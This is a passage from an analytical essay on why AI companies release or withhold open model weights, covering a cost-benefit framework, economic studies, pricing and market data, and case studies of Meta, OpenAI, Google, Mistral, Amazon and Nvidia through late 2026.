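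If holding periods stay the same from year to year, they add a constant amount to the lag and don't affect its trend. If closed labs start to wait longer, the public figures can become misleading. Suppose the lab in the example holds its model for six months and sells it from 1 July. If the open developer works independently and still publishes on 1 September, the measured lag falls from five months to two. Open models would appear to be catching up in public tests, although neither developer has become faster or slower.

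If the open developer needs access to the closed model to learn from it, however, its own model may also arrive three months later, in December. The measured lag stays at five months, but the time between the finishing dates grows from 7.5 months to 10.5. If the closed lab never sells the model, the public figures will never include it. Open models could then match every closed model on sale and still be far behind the best one in existence.

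The public lag is still the one that matters to customers, because they cannot buy an internal model. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal but sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders could then judge what such a model produces, but they might not be able to run their own benchmarks on it or measure how far ahead it is.

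## When it pays a company to release a model

Publishing a finished model's weights pays better than keeping them and selling access if

complements + adoption + recruitment + outside improvements + weaker rivals > lost sales + help to competitors + added risk

Each term is the difference that publishing makes to the company's profit over the following years:

- *Complements* are other products that sell better when more people use the model, such as chips, cloud services or technical support.
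- *Adoption* is the later profit from people who start with the free model and then pay for a subscription, a successor or a custom version.
- *Recruitment* is the value of attracting researchers who want other people to see and use their work.
- *Outside improvements* are the bug reports, training methods and software that other people contribute and the company can use in its next model.
- *Weaker rivals* means the profit the company gains later because a free model takes customers and investors away from competitors.
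- *Lost sales* are profits that go to other hosts, or that disappear because customers run the model themselves.
- *Help to competitors* is what the company loses when rivals study the weights or build a better product on them.
- *Added risk* is the expected cost of misuse, lawsuits and regulation, beyond what a closed model would bring.

Training costs matter when a company decides whether to train a model, but not when it decides whether to release it, because by then the money has been spent. Releasing a finished model can therefore be the company's best choice and still bring in too little to pay for training the next one.

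A company that releases a model's weights usually loses only some of its sales. Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the weights are only one part of the service customers buy. Customers also pay for software that lets the model use tools, access to current information, enough computers to answer quickly, and a contract with someone who is liable when things go wrong. A company that is short of computers may lose very little, because it could not have served the extra customers anyway. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

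### An invented example

Suppose three companies have each trained an equally good model. One makes its money by selling access to its models, one sells chips and cloud services, and one is a challenger with few customers. The table gives invented profit figures for each company, in millions of dollars. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for today's model, and the figure after it is for a successor worth about five times as much to customers.

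| | Access seller | Chip and cloud company | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 5 → 15 | 60 → 200 | 5 → 15 |
| Adoption | 10 → 15 | 10 → 15 | 25 → 30 |
| Recruitment | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 10 → 10 |
| Outside improvements | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Weaker rivals | 5 → 15 | 15 → 40 | 10 → 25 |
| Lost sales | −60 → −300 | −10 → −50 | −5 → −100 |
| Help to competitors | −15 → −45 | −10 → −30 | −5 → −30 |
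| Added risk | −5 → −20 | −5 → −20 | −5 → −20 |
| Net gain from publishing | −45 → −305 | +75 → +170 | +45 → −60 |

The access seller should keep both models closed, and it has a much stronger reason to do so with the better one. The chip and cloud company should release both, because a more useful model makes people buy more computing. The challenger should release today's model, since the company has almost no sales to lose and needs to get noticed. But the successor is good enough to win paying customers, so the challenger should keep that one closed. The prediction that companies will stop releasing their best models is mostly about companies in the challenger's position.

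Two changes to the example would reverse these answers. If being the only host would have brought the cloud company another $180 million of business, its lost sales would rise from $50 million to $230 million, and it would lose $10 million by publishing the successor. If someone else has already published a model almost as good as the challenger's successor, customers would not pay the challenger much for access. Its lost sales might then be $30 million instead of $100 million, and it would gain $10 million by publishing.

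### Making a complement cheap

The chip and cloud company in the example follows a strategy that Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, described in *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He used it to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. Flights and hotel rooms are complements, so when flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there. A company should therefore want its products' complements to be as cheap as possible. They are cheapest when many competitors sell versions that customers cannot tell apart, so "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks Spolsky probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1990s book on technology economics by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

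Microsoft is Spolsky's most successful example. It licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Competition between manufacturers drove down the price of PCs, and every extra PC sold needed an operating system.

Other companies did less well. Netscape gave away its browser to sell server software, but the server business disappointed and a later owner dropped it. Sun sold computers but promoted Java, a programming language that let the same software run on anybody's computers, which made Sun's own easier to replace. The strategy works only if the company still has something scarce to sell once the complement is cheap.

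A model complements the chips or cloud services that Nvidia or Amazon sells, while for Anthropic or Moonshot the model is the product. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) makes a similar distinction between OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, and Meta, which treated AI as a tool for its other businesses. Meta also hoped that other companies would standardise on its models, because it could then build their innovations into its own products more easily.

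Chip makers want cheap models because they increase demand for chips, but they have less reason to pay for those models themselves. Nvidia also sells chips to companies that run Chinese open-weight models, so its own releases help it only by creating demand that those models would not. Chip makers should therefore have the most reason to release models when other open developers are falling behind.

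A free model makes the closed product much cheaper only if customers are willing to switch. Spolsky also thought it was much harder for hardware companies to make software interchangeable than for software companies to make hardware interchangeable. He kept using Microsoft's browser, although a free rival had every feature he wanted, because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. Switching between AI models is often easier, but Taboga lists several things that tie customers to one provider, including saved conversations, access permissions and connections to other software.

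### What formal models predict

Economists have built mathematical models of the release decision. Each covers only some of the terms in the inequality, and their results differ on what makes a company close its AI models.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, imagines a company whose model is better than the best free one. If the company keeps it closed, it can sell access, but only its own work improves the model. If it publishes the model, it earns nothing from access, but everyone's work improves it:

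closed: next quality = current quality + ψ × own computing

open: next quality = current quality + ψ × own computing + φ × outsiders' computing

Here ψ and φ measure how effectively the computing power people use to adapt the model improves it. While the company keeps its model closed, outsiders improve the free rival instead.

The company therefore publishes only if its lead over the free model is below some threshold, and it never publishes if outsiders contribute very little. Medium-sized companies have the most reason to publish. A small company has few products of its own that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to sell access, while a company that owns most of the possible applications does not need outsiders' help.

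Data on 86 models fit the threshold. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open one on MMLU, a general knowledge test scored out of 100, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, the model's absolute quality made almost no difference. This is a correlation, since developers differ in many other ways, and it describes an earlier market, since the sample ends before DeepSeek-R1.

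If a company still gives up little by releasing a model only slightly better than the best free one, releases can continue even as models become more valuable, as long as some strong model stays free and the others stay only slightly ahead. But relying on a strong free model makes openness fragile. If the developer of the best open model keeps its next one closed, the best free alternative stops improving. Other developers' leads over it then grow, which gives them more reason to stop publishing, so one company's decision could lead others to close their models one after another.

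Habibi also tried to measure improvements made by people outside the company. After Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, language-model researchers became 40% to 140% more active on the code-sharing site GitHub, relative to people working on projects unrelated to AI. Their activity was already rising before the release, and interest in AI was surging at the time, so Llama may not have caused all of the increase. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the work was useful to Meta.

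#### The University of Florida study

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, ask whether openness pays for itself immediately or only later. In their model, people who build applications choose a model by its quality, openness and price. The model's developer anticipates this and chooses a degree of openness between 0 and 1. Openness attracts users, whose fine-tuning methods, data and bug reports improve the next version:

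next quality = ρ × current quality + θ × number of downstream developers + effect of model size + chance

The company then increases openness until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

extra cost of openness = φ × extra users now + ν × extra quality later

In this equation, φ is what a user is worth to the company today, for example as a buyer of cloud services, and ν is what a better future model is worth.

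Jamison and Yu applied the model to 95 open models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI offered between July 2023 and October 2025. They counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each one every month. They measured each model's openness as the average of six scores, for its weights, licence, data, architecture, and how freely others could fine-tune it and run it.

Immediate gains covered less than half the cost of releasing models openly. If companies were choosing sensibly, they must have expected later gains to cover the rest. Only Alibaba, which sells cloud services alongside its Qwen models, had a clearly positive immediate return.

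The estimated benefit from outside developers was modest. Having 100 more of them was associated with an increase of 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average model had about 24 outside developers, which implies a gain of 0.012, or about 5% of the average model's quality.

Openness also attracted fewer extra users to better models. By the study's estimates, the effect falls to zero at a quality score of 0.43 and is negative above that. The median model scored 0.17 and the best 0.575, so the effect was negative only for the strongest models. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for very large models because most developers cannot run them themselves and have to pay a cloud company anyway.

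The evidence for later gains is indirect. Nobody can observe what openness costs a company, so Jamison and Yu picked the costs that made companies' actual choices look most sensible. They then looked for the combination of immediate and later gains that best matched those costs. To set the costs, they assumed a user was worth 2.5 units today, but the next step of the calculation put the value at 0.03. They repeated the calculation to try to reconcile the two numbers, but the results were unstable.

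A more serious limitation for predicting the future of open models is that every model in the sample had published weights. Their openness scores differ only because of factors like licences and information about data. The study may help explain why some open developers share more than others, but it cannot show when a company will stop publishing weights.

#### When customers learn to use one model

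Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, concentrate on keeping customers. A company sells access to a model, and a customer adapts it for an application. Later a cheap rival appears. The customer's experience makes it easier to stay, but whatever the company has disclosed also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. If both charge the same price, the customer stays when

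k × Q ≥ η

Q is how much the customer used the first model, k is how much that experience saves, and η is the company's openness.

If experience is worth little, the company expects to lose the customer, so it opens up completely and charges a high fee while it can. If experience is worth more, the company becomes less open so that the customer will stay. If experience is worth more still, the company cuts its fee to encourage use, and the customer gains enough experience that the company can safely be more open. In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, openness is at its maximum of 1.5 when k, the value of experience, is 0.1, falls to 0.33 when k is 0.2, and rises to 1.29 when k is 0.25.

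A challenger that closes its models as it gains customers might therefore open them again once those customers depend on it. But in this economic model, only the company sells access to its AI model, whereas anyone can host published weights, so the analysis leaves out the main cause of lost sales in the invented example. "Openness" here also includes documentation and tools, which a company can share without publishing weights.

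### Revenue-share licences and paid hosting

A company can recover some of the lost sales with a revenue-share licence. In the invented example, the challenger loses $60 million by publishing its better model without one. If other hosts earn $250 million from that model and pay the challenger 30%, it receives $75 million. Even if the licence deters some users and reduces the value of adoption by $10 million, the challenger gains $5 million by publishing.

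The licence also limits how far hosts can undercut the developer. A host that spends $10 on computing per million tokens could break even by charging $10 under a permissive licence, but would have to charge $14.29 if it owed the developer 30% of its revenue. Most hosts charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. At that price, Moonshot would receive $4.50 from a 30% share without using any of its own computers.

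With paid hosting, the company earns money by running the model itself. Until August 2026, Alibaba charged for running Qwen on its cloud, while customers who used their own data centres mostly paid nothing, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026). Hosting needs no special licence, but the developer needs computers and has to compete with everyone else who offers the model. A developer that depends on hosting earns most if it runs its model more cheaply than others or offers better service.

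Neither source of income has yet been shown to pay for a model near the frontier. In the 2025 accounts described earlier, revenue covered 17% of spending at MiniMax and 9% at Z.ai. Moonshot's revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June 2026, according to Taboga, but that was before Kimi K3 and its licence. The month before, the company had raised more than $2 billion from investors, according to 凤凰网's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026). Hosts would have to earn about $6.7 billion from Kimi for Moonshot's 30% share to reach $2 billion.

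Some companies have agreed to pay Moonshot. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft has a revenue-sharing arrangement with Moonshot and that the American cloud company DigitalOcean has a commercial agreement with it. Neither disclosed a percentage. In late August, Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were still at an early stage. The companies had not settled how to divide the revenue, who could see customers' data, or how to check the number of tokens each cloud company processed. Without such a check, a developer has to trust its licensees to report what they owe.

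Charging American companies also adds risk. The newsletter Interconnected argues that these agreements will expose Moonshot much more to American law. In July, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. If it did, Moonshot might be unable to collect its share.

Alibaba's next decision suggests that such a licence may not always be enough to keep a company releasing its models. In November 2026, three months after releasing Qwen3.8-Max under one, Alibaba launched a new flagship and kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens, less than the $2 that overseas customers paid for Qwen3.8-Max at launch (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*), so Alibaba did not use the closed weights to raise its price. It may expect to earn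 more from having every customer on its own cloud than from a share of other hosts' revenue, but it could also have had reasons unrelated to the licence.

### What buyers pay for

The more customers will pay for the best closed model, the more a company gives up by publishing one of similar quality. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. By July 2026, the price difference between the best open and closed models had become much smaller. The table, based on figures in Taboga, shows prices per million tokens and what it cost to run each model through all the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

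| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many more tokens to finish the tests, so the total cost was only 29% lower. It was also the slowest of the six. Moonshot evidently thought people would pay nearly frontier prices for an open-weight model. DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, with output prices rising to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level. Mozilla calls this the first increase in an open model's list price.

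Usage of open models has grown very quickly. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost $1.86 per million on average and open models only $0.23. Taboga estimated how the market changed after that:

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models from the four leading US labs (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
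| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell sharply in the first half of 2026, but customers used nearly three times as many of the labs' tokens in July as in January. Open models seem to have taken most of the new work without reducing the amount the labs already had.

Shares of tokens also understate how much money goes to closed models. If the four labs' tokens still cost $1.86 per million and all others $0.23, the labs' 23% of tokens would account for about 70% of spending. Prices have changed since 2025, so this is only an illustration. OpenRouter also does not represent the whole market, as Epoch AI has warned.

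Open-weight models' share of tokens also rose on a second marketplace, Vercel, which connects software developers to many AI models. It went from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). The companies in the article were dividing their work much as Lambert expects, keeping closed models for the hard problems. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes tools for building apps, compared using a frontier model for everything to "chartering a jet to cross the street".

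Businesses also pay for convenience. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to end up in a finished product. Respondents mentioned computing costs (27%), security and legal compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) more often than poor performance (17%) as problems with open models. Closed labs usually handle these other problems for their customers. This supports Taboga's point that a company can publish its weights and still have a service to sell, provided it can build a good one.

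Buyers switch to cheaper models when the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga. But many customers still pay two or three times as much for the best closed models, so keeping a model closed is attractive for any developer that reaches the frontier. It is less attractive for a developer slightly behind the frontier, because its customers can already get GLM-5.2 or a similar model for a fraction of the price.

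### How financial markets reacted

Investors' reactions give some idea of whom a release hurts. Taboga compared share prices around the launches of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
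| Z.ai | not listed | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by about the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies fell most. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, so the news was that another company could make a model close to the frontier. This was worst for Z.ai and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had few other products. Alibaba also publishes models, but it has shops, a cloud business and millions of customers.

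If this reading is right, the "weaker rivals" term mostly measures harm to other open developers. Releasing a strong model may then make it harder for those developers to raise money for their next models, and so leave fewer companies keeping open models close to the frontier.

Nvidia's share price fell in January 2025, which seems to contradict the idea that cheap models help chip makers, but investors may have been wrong about demand. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $44 billion in early 2025 and had reached $82 billion a year later, although its sales could have grown for many reasons besides open models.

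These price changes do not measure the effect of the releases. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The changes also cannot isolate the effect of openness, because R1 was cheap as well as open, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights more than a week after the prices in the table.

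In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied a larger sample of 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Björkegren tracked interest rates on long-term US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Rates typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. Across all releases, these changes roughly cancelled out.

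Investors may have expected open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to make more companies borrow money for their own computers. The difference did not depend on how good a model was, how far behind the frontier it was, or whether it came from China. But the 47 periods of 31 trading days total about twice as many days as the whole sample, so most days belonged to more than one release, and Björkegren used a regression to separate the overlapping effects. In some of the tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The results also assume that companies did not choose release dates for reasons connected with interest rates.

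Neither study measures what publishing a model was worth to the company that did it. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no listed shares when they launched these models, and a fall in a rival's share price is not income for them. Even a listed company's share price moves only if the news surprises investors. If they already expect the company to publish its next model, the price may not move on the day, even if the decision costs the company billions.

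## What American and European companies have done with their best models

A company's decisions are better evidence of what a release is worth to it than share prices are, because the company knows its costs and expected sales. If the prediction is right, we should see companies publish their models while the models earn little and stop once customers start to pay. This section covers Meta in detail because it stopped publishing its best model and then started again.

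### Meta's case for openness

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". As Nolan (2025) recalled in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Zuckerberg also argued that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for a closed lab, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models.

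Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* includes his arguments about safety. He argues that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults. He also argues that models learn from information already on the internet, so the question is whether one helps a criminal more than a search engine would. Finally, he argues that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. This last argument works better for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first, than for biological weapons, where extra computing power does little to stop an attack.

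Zuckerberg kept open the option of withholding models. He said on a podcast that year that publishing them might no longer be safe if the abilities of AI changed significantly.

### The retreat

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed developers. Meta had previewed a much larger version, Behemoth, but held it back. It then hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $15 billion deal, and put him in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

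At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The only reason he gave was safety. The same month, CNBC reported that leaders of the new group wanted a more powerful closed model. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source had not changed.

By December Meta's commercial motive was much clearer. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg was turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. The failure of Llama 4 was an important cause of the change, according to CNBC reporting carried in Newsio's *From llamas to avocados* (2025). Some people at Meta were also upset that DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's architecture in R1.

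In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Shortly before, Axios' *Scoop* had reported that Meta planned to eventually publish versions of its new models, after removing some proprietary pieces and checking that a release would not create new dangers. Some of the largest models would stay closed.

Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, according to *Life After Llama*. That put it fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 at 57 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53. By the end of the month the two best open-weight models had reached 54. Meta was therefore withholding a model slightly weaker than ones anybody could download, and could not have charged much extra for access. Muse Spark 1.1 was the first version Meta offered through its new paid interface, at a price far below those of comparable American models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta, like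 Google, can subsidise its models with advertising revenue.

### The return

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights on 5 August 2026. Five days later it promised to publish them (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). That day it also released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. Hugging Face (2026) describes Glimmer as distilled from Muse.

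Meta kept its promise on 15 October, when it released the larger model as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta says it runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

| Model | Launch | Publication of the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | At launch | Llama licence, with the 700-million-user clause |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | At launch, except for Behemoth | Llama licence, with the same clause |
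| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld at launch | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026, after 71 days | Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | At launch | Apache 2.0 |

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the terms for Muse Spark Open let "many developers" use it for free, which implies that some cannot. Meta has thus done much the same as Alibaba did with Qwen3.8, putting a permissive licence on the small model and a restrictive one on the large model.

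Meta was also the only seller of its new model for the first ten weeks. According to Cloutier and colleagues, closed labs now release a model every 51 days on average, so a customer who waited for the weights would have seen one or two newer closed models come out. If a company at the frontier did the same, its open models would trail its own closed ones by ten weeks, which is less than the current lag between open and closed models. A delayed release could therefore give the developer most of the early sales without widening that lag.

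Even so, Meta has not gone back to its 2024 policy. Zuckerberg said in a September interview, "It's not that everything we do is open source either", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

### Which of Meta's reasons fit the record

Safety may explain the delay. In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the remaining catastrophic risks were acceptable for release "in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. That conclusion relied partly on safeguards that Meta applies while running the model, which people who download a copy don't have to use. Before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta gave it extra safety training, and it says the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. Zuckerberg also gave an independent board the power to approve the criteria and review whether releases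 meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Ten weeks is a reasonable time for this work. However, the extra training is weak protection because users can train it away.

Safety is a weaker explanation for Meta's original decision to withhold the model. Meta published a later version six months afterwards, so it cannot have thought that models this strong were too dangerous to release at all. It could reply that by October another strong model added little to what criminals could already download, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3 in July and Z.ai had followed with GLM-5.3.

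But that reply fits commercial interests just as well. The added danger from releasing a model and the sales a company could lose by doing so are both small when the model is weaker than the best open one, and both greatest when it is at the frontier. Safety and profit are therefore usually reasons for the same decision, so the decision alone doesn't show which one mattered.

The two motives are easier to tell apart with old models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, open models had already overtaken it, so publishing the weights would have created little extra danger and lost the company almost no sales. OpenAI still kept them private. It may have wanted to hide details of the design, or to avoid giving evidence to the publishers and authors who were suing it over training data. By contrast, Elon Musk's xAI published Grok 2.5 that August while selling Grok 4.

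The complaint about copying is the weakest of Meta's reasons. DeepSeek did benefit from Llama, and it even published versions of Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. But The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* reports that Meta also used its rivals' models, namely Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, to train Avocado, the model meant to end its openness. By August, Zuckerberg was defending the practice in general, writing that it was important to protect the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). If copying had been a decisive objection in 2025, it should still have been one in October 2026.

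Competition explains more of the sequence. After Llama 4, Meta had an expensive new team, no successful model and rivals who were earning billions from theirs, so it tried to build something it could sell. A year later it had a respectable model that was still not the best. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that openness would set Meta apart from its rivals, reassure investors and give it a political argument for government support. At the time, Zuckerberg was asking the US government to remove obstacles that he said held back American open models, including limits on training data.

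Meta also has other ways to earn money from AI. In September it launched a personal agent, also called Muse, which gives each user about 100 million free tokens a week. Zuckerberg plans to charge heavy users and eventually to take a small cut of the transactions the agent arranges. Business owners can connect the agent to Meta's advertising systems. Outsiders can download the underlying model, but they don't have Meta's billions of users, so publishing the weights puts little of this income at risk. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg presents a wide balance of power as the foundation of safety. He may believe this, but he believed something similar in 2024, and Meta still kept Muse Spark closed.

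### What the leading labs publish

Among the three leading closed labs, OpenAI and Google publish some lesser models, while Anthropic has released no Claude weights.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license. The two models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, were the first language models whose weights OpenAI had published since GPT-2. OpenAI said the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, a small closed model it had released in April. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was much stronger than either gpt-oss model.

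OpenAI postponed that release in July to run more safety tests because, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, a release can't be undone. To see what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, the company then trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's own o3 and added little to what other open models could already do in biology, so OpenAI went ahead with the release.

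The test shows that a company can examine the danger of a release in advance instead of only asserting it. But gpt-oss was never going to take many customers from GPT-5, so the test doesn't show whether OpenAI would release a model that passed and was also worth a lot of money.

Google publishes Gemma, a family of small models that it builds with research from its closed Gemini models. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a more open licence than the use-restricted terms it had used before, but it kept its best model closed. That spring Gemma 4 scored 18 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the Intelligence Index.

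Google is the most informative case of the three. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to their models, so they have a clear reason not to give the best ones away. Google earns most of its money from advertising, but it also rents out computers and makes its own AI chips, so cheap models should help it for the same reasons they help Amazon and Nvidia. Yet it keeps Gemini closed, which suggests that a company's competitive position can matter more than its source of income. The comparison is imperfect because Google also sells subscriptions and access to Gemini.

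### The challengers

Mistral has switched between releasing its models and keeping them closed. It released its first models under permissive licences, but kept Mistral Large closed when it launched in February 2024. Mistral ranked that model second only to GPT-4 among those sold through an API. That July, it released the weights of the model's successor under a licence that barred commercial use without a separate agreement. It kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December. By then, its models were well behind those of the leading labs.

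Thinking Machines and Reflection AI are younger companies. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in 2025, and its first product was a service that lets customers fine-tune open models. A good free model makes such a service more useful. The company's latest model, Inkling 2 Small, came out on 5 November 2026, and Lambert called it the best Western open-weight model in a while, though far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 on a promise to build open models at the frontier. It introduced a model called Beam on 5 October 2026.

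Neither start-up has yet had much to lose by releasing its models openly. Both need customers, attention and recruits, and both can live on investors' money. The decision will be harder if one of them builds a model that people would pay frontier prices for.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, the first open-weight model it has built from scratch, although its cloud already offered more than 100 from other developers. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion at a time. The release surprised people who follow open models, because Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed, and in July it had laid off staff and shut its AGI lab, which had been developing advanced models. On Lambert's podcast, his co-host Florian Brand said everyone had assumed that Nova was dead.

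Amazon has a motive to offer Ergo because it sells computing, and each customer who chooses the model on its cloud is also a customer for its Trainium chips. The chips run Ergo at more than 400 tokens per second, or 2,200 with a new system Amazon announced the same day, according to Gillin. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, a third and a fifth of Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3. Amazon's chief executive had also told investors that customers wanted a good open model and were worried about depending on China, according to Lambert.

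Accounts of Ergo's licence differ. Gillin writes that organisations may run, modify and redistribute the model without licence charges if they follow an acceptable use policy. Brand called it a revenue-sharing licence. Both could be right if only large companies that host Ergo for others have to pay. That would matter to the business case, because rival clouds are the companies most likely to take Amazon's hosting revenue.

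### Nvidia's money and Jensen Huang

Nvidia develops its own open models, called Nemotron, and has invested in Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection, as well as in OpenAI and Anthropic. If it lost interest in open models, several American and European developers could suffer at once.

Besides wanting to sell more chips, Nvidia has a defensive reason to support open models. In *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), Lambert explains that Nvidia does not want a handful of customers to become so powerful that they develop their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do, and cut into its profits. Nvidia is safer selling to many small companies that run open models.

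Nvidia would still have that interest under a new chief executive, but Lambert thought its support for open models depended heavily on Jensen Huang, who has run the company since its founding in 1993. Lambert called open models one of Huang's "more ambitious, founder-style bets". The return is slow and hard to measure, and a new chief executive under pressure to deliver chips and calm investors could easily cut the support.

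Huang also supported open models politically. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the US government not to crack down on open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X, which got more than 11 million views, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026).

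OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter. Constantin says they would gain the most from a crackdown, which is plausible, but not signing is weak evidence of what a company wants, and OpenAI and Google had both published open models. Signing also did not commit a company to publish anything, and Microsoft signed while developing its own closed MAI models.

Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, according to GadgetBond's *Jensen Huang returns as NVIDIA CEO after 11 days* (2026). Two days later, Lambert wrote that Huang had been "flooding the zone with funding" and that the money would very likely dry up. He also worried that nobody as influential would defend open models if politicians turned against them after a serious cyberattack.

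The forecast depended on Huang staying away, but on 23 November Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him as president, chief executive and director. The company said the board was satisfied with his candour and that input from senior levels of the US government had left it confident he posed no risk to national security. By 2 December the episode was being called a "blip" on Lambert's podcast.

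Huang's position is less secure than before. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the intelligence effort, and so is the government. The board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer. More supervision could make Nvidia more cautious about supporting models that foreign rivals can download, although that is a guess.

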